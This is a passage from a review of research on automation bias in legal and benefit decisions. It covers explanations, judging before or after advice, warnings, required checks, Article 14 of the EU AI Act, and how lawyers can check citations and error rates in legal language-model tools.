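
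An inaccurate system can still be useful if users can easily check its answers. Suppose a system sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let users recognise its correct answers with certainty. A user who is right 80% of the time without the system can accept those answers and work out the rest, raising their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82%. The example ignores the time spent checking, which would matter in an office.

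The test gives a different result for each line of the trace in Marta's claim. The income condition is easy to verify because the trace shows the amounts and the limit, and the official only has to compare them with the payslips and the statute. The household condition takes as much work to verify as it did to answer, because the trace shows only the official's "yes".

Refusals are also harder to verify than awards. To verify an award, a reader only has to check that the claimant meets every condition of one rule that leads to it, whereas verifying a refusal requires checking that every route to entitlement fails. Fok and Weld make a similar point about mazes, where a drawn path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way out. Marta's allowance has only one route, but real benefit law has many exceptions. A trace for a refusal should therefore list every route and the condition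 that blocked it.

According to Fok and Weld, an explanation doesn't have to reflect how the system reached its answer, as long as it helps the user verify the answer. Marta's trace, by contrast, is completely faithful to the program's reasoning but is little help with the one answer that was wrong.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't allow verification, and people using the system did no better than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. In five, the explanations did allow verification, and people using the system did better than either alone. In the other three, people using the system also did better than either alone, but they did so even without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

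### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran an influential early test of whether explanations help. They noticed that explanations had seemed to help in earlier studies only when the system was much more accurate than the users. Anything that made people agree with such a system would have improved their results. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good.

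The study's 1,626 participants, all online workers, judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which do not require knowledge of law. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation and confidence level, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or passages that supported the recommendation. For the LSAT questions, it was a written argument of up to two sentences. The researchers wrote one for every answer option, so even a wrong recommendation came with a plausible argument.

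On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. Explaining the recommended answer tended to help when the system was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions it made people less accurate when the system was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw an explanation did slightly better when the system was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were more obvious.

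Bansal and colleagues also added reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with the system's uncertain recommendations less often, but their final answers were no more accurate. This is a problem for the fifth premise, since doubting the advice isn't enough to find the right answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with language models. Each of their 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions using answers the researchers had prepared, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

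| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is why the wrong answers were so convincing. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike, as the persuasion argument predicts. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers, even though 189 people never opened one. People who saw both explanations and sources agreed with wrong answers about as often as people who saw neither. A rule trace with links to the statute combines an explanation with sources, so designers shouldn't assume that the links will cancel out the persuasive effect of the trace.

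Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. One of the contradictory explanations stated that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had this flaw, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that Marta's trace would be more useful if it displayed the rent next to "shares a household: yes".

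Written explanations can mislead experts too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring with help from an AI system. When the system showed only a wrong label, the tutors erred 66% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. When the system gave only written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

### When explanations reduced over-reliance

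The clearest evidence that explanations can help users find errors comes from the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Across five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI system, mostly to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. The system's accuracy was usually 80%. When it was wrong, the path it suggested went through a wall.

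Highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to people weighing the effort of checking the path against the effort of solving the maze themselves. A small maze takes about as little effort to solve as to check, so the explanation saves nothing, but in a large maze it saves a great deal of effort.

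The form of the explanation also affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Some participants received the path as written directions ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. They accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people who received no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance, with or without a highlighted path.

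A printed rule trace is more like the written directions than the highlighted path, because the reader has to match each line to a separate document. Developers could reduce that work by displaying the tenancy agreement and the courts' definition of a shared household beside the answer. But they couldn't copy the blue line, because a program that could identify its wrong answers wouldn't need anyone to check them. An official also has to know some law to see that a lodger doesn't share a household, whereas anyone can see a wrong turn in a maze.

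Few experiments have tested explanations with legal users. The Default Assistant study comes closest, because Worledge and colleagues drew on Fok and Weld's argument when they designed the assistant's links to the case file. The time savings fit that argument. Law students with the assistant saved 30% to 34% of their time on the four requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. Checking who owned the debt took more reasoning, and the saving was only 18%, which could have been due to chance. Marta's household is more like the ownership question, because a link would help the official find the tenancy agreement but not interpret it.

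However, every student with the assistant received both recommendations and quotations, so the study can't show how much the quotations contributed. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI help. Highlighting passages in the original text cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This somewhat supports directing readers to the evidence instead of retelling it, but measures of speed and quality don't show whether readers catch wrong advice.

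### The Dutch tax authority's method

*Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) presents an explanation method developed at the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration. The administration writes its rules in a restricted form of Dutch that both lawyers and computers can read. The method copies these rules into a graph, where points represent rules and facts and lines show which depends on which. Users choose from a list of set questions, and the answer appears as text, a table or a diagram.

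Zuurmond and colleagues tried the method on the system that calculates interest on tax assessments and designed explanations for two groups of staff. The specialists who build the rule base can ask whether the program can produce every result it should. For instance, if no rule supplies the start date of the interest period, the table and diagram show the gap. Customer-service staff can ask why a taxpayer has to pay interest. The screen shows the rule with a link to the statute, the conditions that were met (such as a late payment), and a diagram of how they led to the result.

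The method can answer "what" and "why" questions, but not "what if" or "why not", because the graph stores the connections between rules but can't recalculate a decision. For the same reason, it can't detect that two conditions in a rule contradict each other. These are serious gaps for a user looking for errors, since a refused claimant most wants to know "why not".

Zuurmond and colleagues present a worked case but report no user test, so there is no evidence yet on whether the method helps staff find errors, or even whether they understand and like the explanations. A useful test would give customer-service staff some decisions with a misstated rule and others with a wrong payment date, and compare staff who had the explanation with staff who didn't. Fok and Weld's argument implies that the explanation would help mainly with the misstated rules.

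The taxpayer may be the best person to spot wrong dates in the explanation, because they can compare a payment date with a bank statement in a minute.

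## Order of advice, ready-made drafts, warnings and required checks

Besides adding explanations to the advice, designers can change how officials use it without changing the advice itself, for example by asking officials for their own answer first or by leaving a field blank. Such changes are easy to program, but they can take up the user's time or lead to more mistaken overrides.

### Judging before or after the advice

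In most offices the program answers first, and the official then confirms or changes the answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared this order with the reverse in two online experiments. The participants were mostly laypeople who judged whether defendants were guilty.

In the first experiment, 150 people each read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. One group saw the rating first, clicked a button to confirm or modify it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first. Participants could judge the probability of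 guilt as "high", "medium" or "low".

| Participants who were right | AI rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 28 of 76 (37%) | 49 of 74 (66%) |
| Own judgement in both cases, AI right | 48 of 76 (63%) | 26 of 74 (35%) |
| Confirm-or-modify step, AI wrong | 26 of 76 (34%) | 32 of 74 (43%) |

Both right and wrong ratings continued to influence people after disappearing from the screen. The last row matters most to an office that wants to protect its final decisions. Among those who judged the case before seeing a rating, 49 had the third case right, but only 32 were right after seeing the wrong rating, so at least 17 people gave up a correct answer. The difference between the groups at that step could be due to chance.

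Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong rating at the confirm-or-modify step and, judging from the figures, 67 chose "medium". A benefit official can't award half an entitlement, so it is hard to say how those 67 would have decided Marta's claim.

The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and only clear statements. The AI was wrong in three cases. Participants gave their own judgement of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong and the statements pointed to innocence, the average was 28 among people who saw the rating first and 18 among those who judged first. When the AI was wrong and the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 71 and 80 respectively. Seeing a correct rating first made no significant difference this time. At the confirm-or-modify step, the two groups again did almost equally well. When the ratings were wrong,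 30% of those who saw the rating first and 31% of those who judged first were right in all three cases.

Wrong advice distorts judgements made after it, but asking for the judgement first did not clearly improve the final decision. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI for a second opinion, and referring disagreements to a third party. This would at least preserve the person's first answer. It requires an extra answer in every case and a third party's time when there is a disagreement, and the experiments did not measure this extra work.

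Judging first would not have helped Marta, because the official's own misreading produced the wrong advice. Judging first is more likely to help when the mistake comes from elsewhere, such as a misstated income limit or a wrong entry in a register.

### Checking a decision already made

The British benefit project of the 1980s outlined a program that would monitor the clerk's work. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates a similar design for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. A caseworker decides first. A language model then compares the decision with the documents and the state's written policy, and flags discrepancies such as wages that don't match a payslip. An experienced reviewer checks the flags before the state pays.

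States have a strong financial reason to try this. From October 2027, a state must pay part of the cost of benefits if its payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate is overpayments plus underpayments, divided by all benefits paid.

Chohlas-Wood simulated two kinds of review and calculated how many of the errors that auditors had found in real cases each would remove. One uses AI flags. The other uses a statistical risk score to pick cases, which reviewers then have to search for errors themselves. The simulation did not involve a real language model or real reviewers.

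| Assumption | AI flags | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | One flagged discrepancy | A whole part of the case, such as earned income |
| Time per check | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 80% | 50% |

Chohlas-Wood also assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags are correct. The AI can't flag income that the applicant never mentioned.

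The simulation covers 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) with error rates of at least 6%. Risk scores alone brought the rate below 6% in 25 jurisdictions, AI flags alone in 19, and the two combined in 26. Where both the risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, the scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as the combination.

Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. A hundred flags take 500 minutes to check and lead to 64 corrections, or about eight minutes per correction. Searching part of a case takes 20 minutes per correction even if every part searched contains an error, and many contain none. The combination still took less time in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, but only a trial can show whether the flags and the reviewers would perform as well as assumed.

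Automation bias could make the results worse in a way the simulation leaves out. In the simulation, a false flag only takes up five minutes of the reviewer's time, but a real reviewer might believe it and change a payment that was right. The combined method also leads to omission errors, because reviewers of a flagged case check only the flags and leave any other mistakes in the file.

A program that reads the documents, unlike the 1980s design, might flag an apparent conflict between Marta's tenancy agreement and the entry "shares a household: yes". But the simulation can't show whether such flags would help people in Marta's position, because its data cover households that received benefits, not those wrongly refused. A state that reviews cases only to lower its payment error rate has little reason to look for wrongful refusals.

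### Drafts, defaults and the effort of disagreeing

When the program supplies a finished draft, accepting it is the quickest way to clear a file. The official handling Marta's file can accept the draft refusal with one keystroke. To reject it, the official has to reopen the household question, change the answer, run the program again and read a new letter. If the program had prefilled the household answer, the official might never have thought about the question.

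RisCanvi, the system that Agudo and colleagues imitated, estimates the risk that inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. It makes disagreeing harder still, because officials can confirm its rating with one click, while a second person must validate any change. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that officials disagreed with the rating only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

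That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 3.2% appears to cover all ratings, most of which may have been low and correct, while the 18% covers only the high ones. The 3.2% figure also does not show whether officials would have disagreed more often without the extra step. The experiments did not test this either, because both groups used the same two buttons.

The claim that drafts and defaults cause automation bias in legal work is mostly inferred. The unedited drafts in the Dutch municipal files are consistent with it but can't establish it. The annotation experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report* is good evidence that effort matters, but it didn't involve a legal task.

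A sensible compromise would be to prefill facts such as the date of birth and leave questions of judgement blank. A draft sanction letter could likewise contain a gap where the official has to describe the claimant's circumstances. Officials would have to do some typing, would occasionally make typing errors, and might fill every gap with the same stock sentence. Making a draft as easy to reject as to accept would save time but could also lead officials to reject more correct drafts, so an office should count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected drafts before and after such a change.

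### Warnings about errors

A warning adds the least work of these features, since it takes only a few seconds to read. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute report three experiments from a research programme at the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants decided whether a patient had a made-up disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue.

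A fictitious AI system recommended an answer for the first 60 pictures. It was wrong about ten of them, always those with the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of picture the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
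|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, some people read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and others read nothing about accuracy. The "20% wrong" group made fewer mistakes than the group that read nothing about accuracy, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. It also made fewer mistakes on average than the "80% correct" group, but that difference was not significant. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error, but the comparison between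 the two wordings is too weak to establish that this works better.

In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes clearly reduced errors. In the third, which repeated the test, the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on, and during that time both assisted groups did far worse than people who had no AI.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped in the third experiment once the AI was off, because the unwarned group then made significantly more mistakes than people who had never had the AI, and the warned group did not. But an effect of the warning would appear as a difference between the warned and unwarned groups, and that difference wasn't significant. The persistence of the errors is a concern either way, because an official who has accepted prefilled answers that treat lodgers as household members may keep classifying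 lodgers that way when the field is blank.

In the first experiment, the messages did not increase mistakes on pictures the AI got right, so they did not appear to make people reject correct advice more often. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of those pictures were easy and people had little reason to doubt correct advice. In a harder task, a general warning could make users doubt good and bad advice alike.

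Participants in the first experiment who received no accuracy information estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. They knew roughly how often it failed but still followed it too often. A notice that the benefit program sometimes makes mistakes would leave Marta's official with the same problem. A notice beside the household question, warning that the program can't distinguish a lodger from a partner, would at least show the official which answer to check. The Deusto experiments did not test a warning this specific.

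### Required checks

A warning relies on the user to act on it, whereas a cognitive forcing function interrupts the work so that the user has to think before accepting an answer. In one version, users give their own answer before seeing the system's. Other versions delay the advice or show it only on request.

Agudo and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested this idea. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with something similar but lower in carbohydrate. When the AI was wrong, people who decided before seeing its advice did better and followed it less than those who saw the advice first, but they still showed some automation bias.

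The later courtroom experiments give weaker support to the same idea, because the benefit of judging first had largely disappeared by the confirm-or-modify step. Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing the AI's were the most accurate. The results may differ because Green and Chen's participants entered a new estimate of their own, whereas Agudo's had to react to the AI's answer. If so, an office that asks for a first judgement should show it again beside the advice, so that the official has to choose between the two.

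With a more specific required check, the program could hold back Marta's refusal until the official had opened the tenancy agreement and recorded who paid for food. This would direct their attention to the right facts, though they could open the agreement without reading it.

A check takes less time per error caught if it covers only the files where errors are more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and a three-minute check catches 30% of the errors in the files it covers. Checking every file takes 50 hours and catches 30 errors, or 100 minutes per error. If 200 files depend on a household question and contain 60 of the errors, checking only those takes ten hours and catches 18, or about 33 minutes per error. The narrower check catches 12 fewer errors, but an overworked office is more likely to keep doing it properly. By the accuracy formula, either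 check must also avoid making too many correct drafts wrong.

### Training with planted mistakes

Seeded errors can be used to train users as well as test them. Trainees work through practice files, some of which contain wrong drafts, and learn after each file whether they missed a mistake or rejected a good draft. They seldom get this feedback in ordinary work.

The evidence for training legal officials with wrong drafts is indirect. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI system fail early followed its advice less. In their own experiment, they gave no wrong recommendations for the first ten pictures, to avoid a bad first impression. But they also cite research in which an early failure made people too reluctant to use a system. Training that consists mostly of wrong drafts could therefore lead officials to reject correct drafts too.

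The practice files should include plenty of correct drafts, and the trainer should report mistaken overrides as well as missed errors. The mistakes in the drafts also need to resemble those in real work. Over 80% of the unwarned participants in the second and third Deusto experiments noticed that the AI made errors, yet many still followed it on the pictures it always got wrong. General experience of its errors was evidently not enough to prevent this. Benefit officials would need practice with cases involving lodgers, relatives on long visits and couples with two addresses, and with letters that leave out a required step. Such training takes staff away from their files for a few hours, and an office would have to retest them some months later to see whether the effect lasts.

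### Reasons for accepting advice

Many systems ask for a reason only when the user disagrees. The Swedish employment service did this when caseworkers rejected a recommendation for job-search assistance, and the eFLINT design asked for a written reason before a forbidden action. The Swedish data showed that these reasons are useful, but asking for them only when the user disagrees makes acceptance the easier choice, much as the payments for agreeing did in the bail experiment.

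Requiring a reason for acceptance too would remove some of the imbalance. The wording of the request would probably make a large difference. An official can answer "Why do you agree?" by pasting "meets the rules" into every file, but "Which document shows that the claimant shares a household?" is harder to answer without looking at the file.

Even a good question may not catch a legal mistake. Marta's official could write "same address, shared kitchen" and sincerely believe it was right. The physicians who gave up correct answers after finding support in a citation also had reasons. But a recorded reason would show a supervisor that the official had misunderstood the legal term.

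Writing reasons for 1,000 acceptances would take almost 17 hours at one minute each. An office could instead ask for reasons only in every refusal that depends on an open-textured term and in a random sample of other cases. The benefits of asking for reasons have so far only been inferred from how people respond to effort and incentives, and a trial would need to measure whether officials accept fewer wrong drafts or just write more.

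### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mentions automation bias by name. Paragraph 4(b) requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Paragraph 4 also requires that they can interpret the output and can disregard or reverse it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but Article 14 has no such rule for benefit decisions.

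The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates from which Article 14 applies. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as public services and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. Systems in use before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

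Some programs in this field may not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act lists expert and knowledge-based systems among the types of AI that inspection bodies may assess, so it does not exclude the older technology as such. But a particular decision tree must still meet the Act's definition of AI and fall into a high-risk category. Providers can also classify some systems in sensitive areas as not high-risk on the ground that they only support a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this overlooks how strongly a system can influence the person it supports.

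Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that awareness and automation bias are hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single wrong decision that automation bias caused it. Reconstructing the office's work as an experiment would be expensive, and some legal disputes have no agreed right answer to compare with the decision. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the instructions officials received and use time stamps to look for signs of inattention.

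The duty also falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties, because Article 14 addresses only the provider. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but the office using the system controls workload and training. The Act separately requires that office to give its human overseers the necessary competence, training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include making them aware of automation bias, though this isn't in the text.

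Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. That would be inadequate, because people in the third Deusto experiment who had read a warning followed wrong advice almost as often as those who hadn't. Laux and Ruschemeier read the article as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias, because it says that oversight must be effective. Their reading is persuasive, but a court could take the words "remain aware" more literally. They also point out that a provider worried about fines might encourage users to override too much, and the extra mistakes would then fall on the office and the applicants.

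They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias, and suggest that the best standard could be to test each oversight arrangement for this bias. They doubt that legislators would impose such an expensive requirement on every high-risk system. A benefit office could run a small test each year by planting errors in practice files to see whether officials catch them. The results would be better evidence of effective oversight than a record that every official had clicked past a warning.

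## Checking legal answers written by language models

Suppose Marta takes her refusal to a legal advice centre. A volunteer lawyer opens a research tool that uses a language model and types, "My client rents a room in a colleague's flat and they share a kitchen. Do they share a household?" Within seconds the tool returns three fluent paragraphs of advice, with links to court rulings.

The lawyer didn't have to reduce Marta's story to a "yes" or "no", and no developer had to foresee the question. But no fixed rule base limits what the answer can contain, and the answer comes with citations instead of a rule trace. Citations are a weaker substitute because a trace records how the program reached its result, whereas a citation is only a claim that a source supports a sentence, and that claim may be false.

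Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucination-Free?* that the program first searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then passes them to a language model, which uses them to write the answer. The search may find a similarly worded ruling from the wrong jurisdiction, or the model may misread the right ruling. According to Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* (2026), the legal products that Google and Anthropic launched in 2026 also take their citations from connected databases rather than from the model's memory.

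The user's wording can also introduce a mistake. If the lawyer asked for rulings showing that people who share a kitchen share a household, the model might supply some instead of questioning the premise. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) calls this one of the most dangerous patterns. However, the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on questions with a false premise. One of those questions asked for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels, which is a much more obvious mistake than the one about households.

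### Four checks on a citation

If the tool's answer is that adults who share a kitchen share a household, and it cites a ruling, Marta's lawyer has four things to check.

| Check | What could be wrong | What an interface can do |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The model invented the ruling | Look up the citation in a database |
| It supports the claim | The sentence about kitchens was the losing side's argument | Display the passage beside the claim |
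| It is still good law | A higher court later rejected the ruling | Display a warning about later decisions |
| It fits the case | The ruling concerned a married couple | Display the court, date and main facts |

A program can check almost entirely by itself whether a cited case exists. It can also find the relevant passage, but a person has to judge whether that passage supports the answer. A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) asked a commercial tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool gave a plausible answer and cited a real case that did not support it. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided, or presented a party's argument as the court's view. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

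Lawyers do the third check with a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated a ruling. This check can miss outdated law if the answer links to a different case. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied a test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It linked to a different ruling that described *Casey* and that no court had overturned, so a lawyer who checked only the linked ruling's status would have found nothing wrong.

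The fourth check needs the most judgement. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists the factors that determine whether a source supports a legal claim, including jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings. An interface can display all of these, but Marta's lawyer still has to decide whether a ruling about a married couple applies to a lodger.

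A second AI system can do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real court briefs, added model-generated statements about cases, and asked AI systems to find the errors. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and web search, found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented rulings, but only 53% of wrong page references. Overall it caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.8 model caught only 63% of the errors, but about 76% of its warnings were correct.

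These weaknesses could mislead lawyers in opposite ways. Lawyers who find that most of a checker's warnings are false may start to ignore the correct ones too. The share of correct warnings would probably be even smaller in ordinary filings, since errors are probably rarer there than in the test, where half of the brief excerpts contained planted errors. Trusting the checker could also lead to automation bias, with lawyers no longer reading a filing when no warning appears.

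Some false alarms came from gaps in the free database CourtListener. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, compared with 25% for GPT-5. CourtListener also has no information on whether a ruling is still good law, so the third check is difficult without a commercial subscription. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free checking tools from the Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener.

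None of the four checks will find a ruling that the answer left out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a design for flagging both omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of sworn testimony. This is feasible because everything the summary should cover is in one transcript. The rulings relevant to a research question are not collected in one document, so a lawyer would have to redo the research to find what was omitted.

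### Error rates and their dates

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial tools, using 202 preregistered questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. LLRX summarises a later test by the evaluation company Vals AI. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents, then looked up more than 8,000 case citations. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law.

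| Tools | Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI; Westlaw AI-Assisted Research; GPT-4 without a database | Tested March–May 2024 | Hallucinated answers | 17%; 33%; 43% |
| Three legal research tools; ChatGPT with web search; lawyers | Tested July 2025 | Accuracy | 78–81%; 80%; 69% |
| GPT-4o; GPT-5.1 | Models from mid-2024 and late 2025 | Citations to non-existent or wrongly named cases | 1.2%; 6.6% |
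| Meta AI; Perplexity; ChatGPT | Published August 2026 | Wrong answers given with high confidence | 31.7%; 15.0%; 6.7% |

These rows measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The 2024 test counted a whole answer as hallucinated if it contained even one false statement. This partly explains Westlaw's poor result, because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so had more room for mistakes. The Vals test covered Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage but not the Lexis and Westlaw products, so it can't show whether those products improved.

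The lawyers' score of 69% shows that research without AI also goes wrong. But the averages hide difficult areas. In the Vals test, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on questions covering the law of several states. John and colleagues found that Meta AI often applied rules that the legislature had since amended, while rating its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. So users can't rely on a confident tone to decide which answers to check.

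The Vals test, the more recent of the two on legal research tools, is more than a year old. Current products would probably do better, but lawyers still submit filings that contain these tools' mistakes. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), another federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

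Counts of such cases are a poor measure of tool quality because they don't measure how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many errors nobody noticed. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of new cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

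### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an early randomised trial, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools with 127 law students: Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering but had no legal database. The students completed six assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter, with one of the tools or without AI.

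LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that, in the first version of the paper, Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments. On five of the assignments, Vincent AI reduced the time by 14–37% and o1-preview by 12–28%. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. Schwarcz and colleagues state that OpenAI and vLex, the maker of Vincent AI, supplied their tools free but did not fund the trial.

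The finished work contained 11 hallucinations when students used o1-preview and 3 when they used Vincent AI. If the assignments were spread evenly over the three conditions, students used each tool for about 254 pieces of work, so the rates are roughly 4 and 1 per hundred. Students without AI made about as many such errors as those with Vincent AI. vLex advertises in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent AI hallucinated even less than the students without AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance because the numbers are so small.

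These are the errors that remained after the students had finished. Nobody planted mistakes or counted how many the tools made, so the trial can't show how often students caught one. Vincent AI may have made fewer mistakes, or its links may have helped students find them. The Los Angeles court study, which did compare students' answers with the assistant's, found that the students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some.

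According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota ran a third trial, in which about 100 law students completed a series of tasks on an unfamiliar legal subject. One group used AI to summarise the legal rule from five sources, and the other worked without it. The AI group's summaries were 50–70% better. Its members also did better when both groups then applied the rule to a new case without AI, so the earlier help had not prevented them from learning.

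Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak memos often improved, but some of the strongest got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that Bednar and colleagues advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight time limits. The advice is sensible, but the revision task is weak evidence for it. Memos that score unusually well the first time tend to score closer to the average the second time, whatever the student does. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the decline came from this effect and how much came from students accepting harmful suggestions.

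### Laypeople and advice from an unnamed source

Marta might skip the advice centre and ask a chatbot herself. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) tested how laypeople respond to such advice in three experiments with 288 UK residents. Participants read legal problems about traffic, planning and property, along with advice from a lawyer or a language model.

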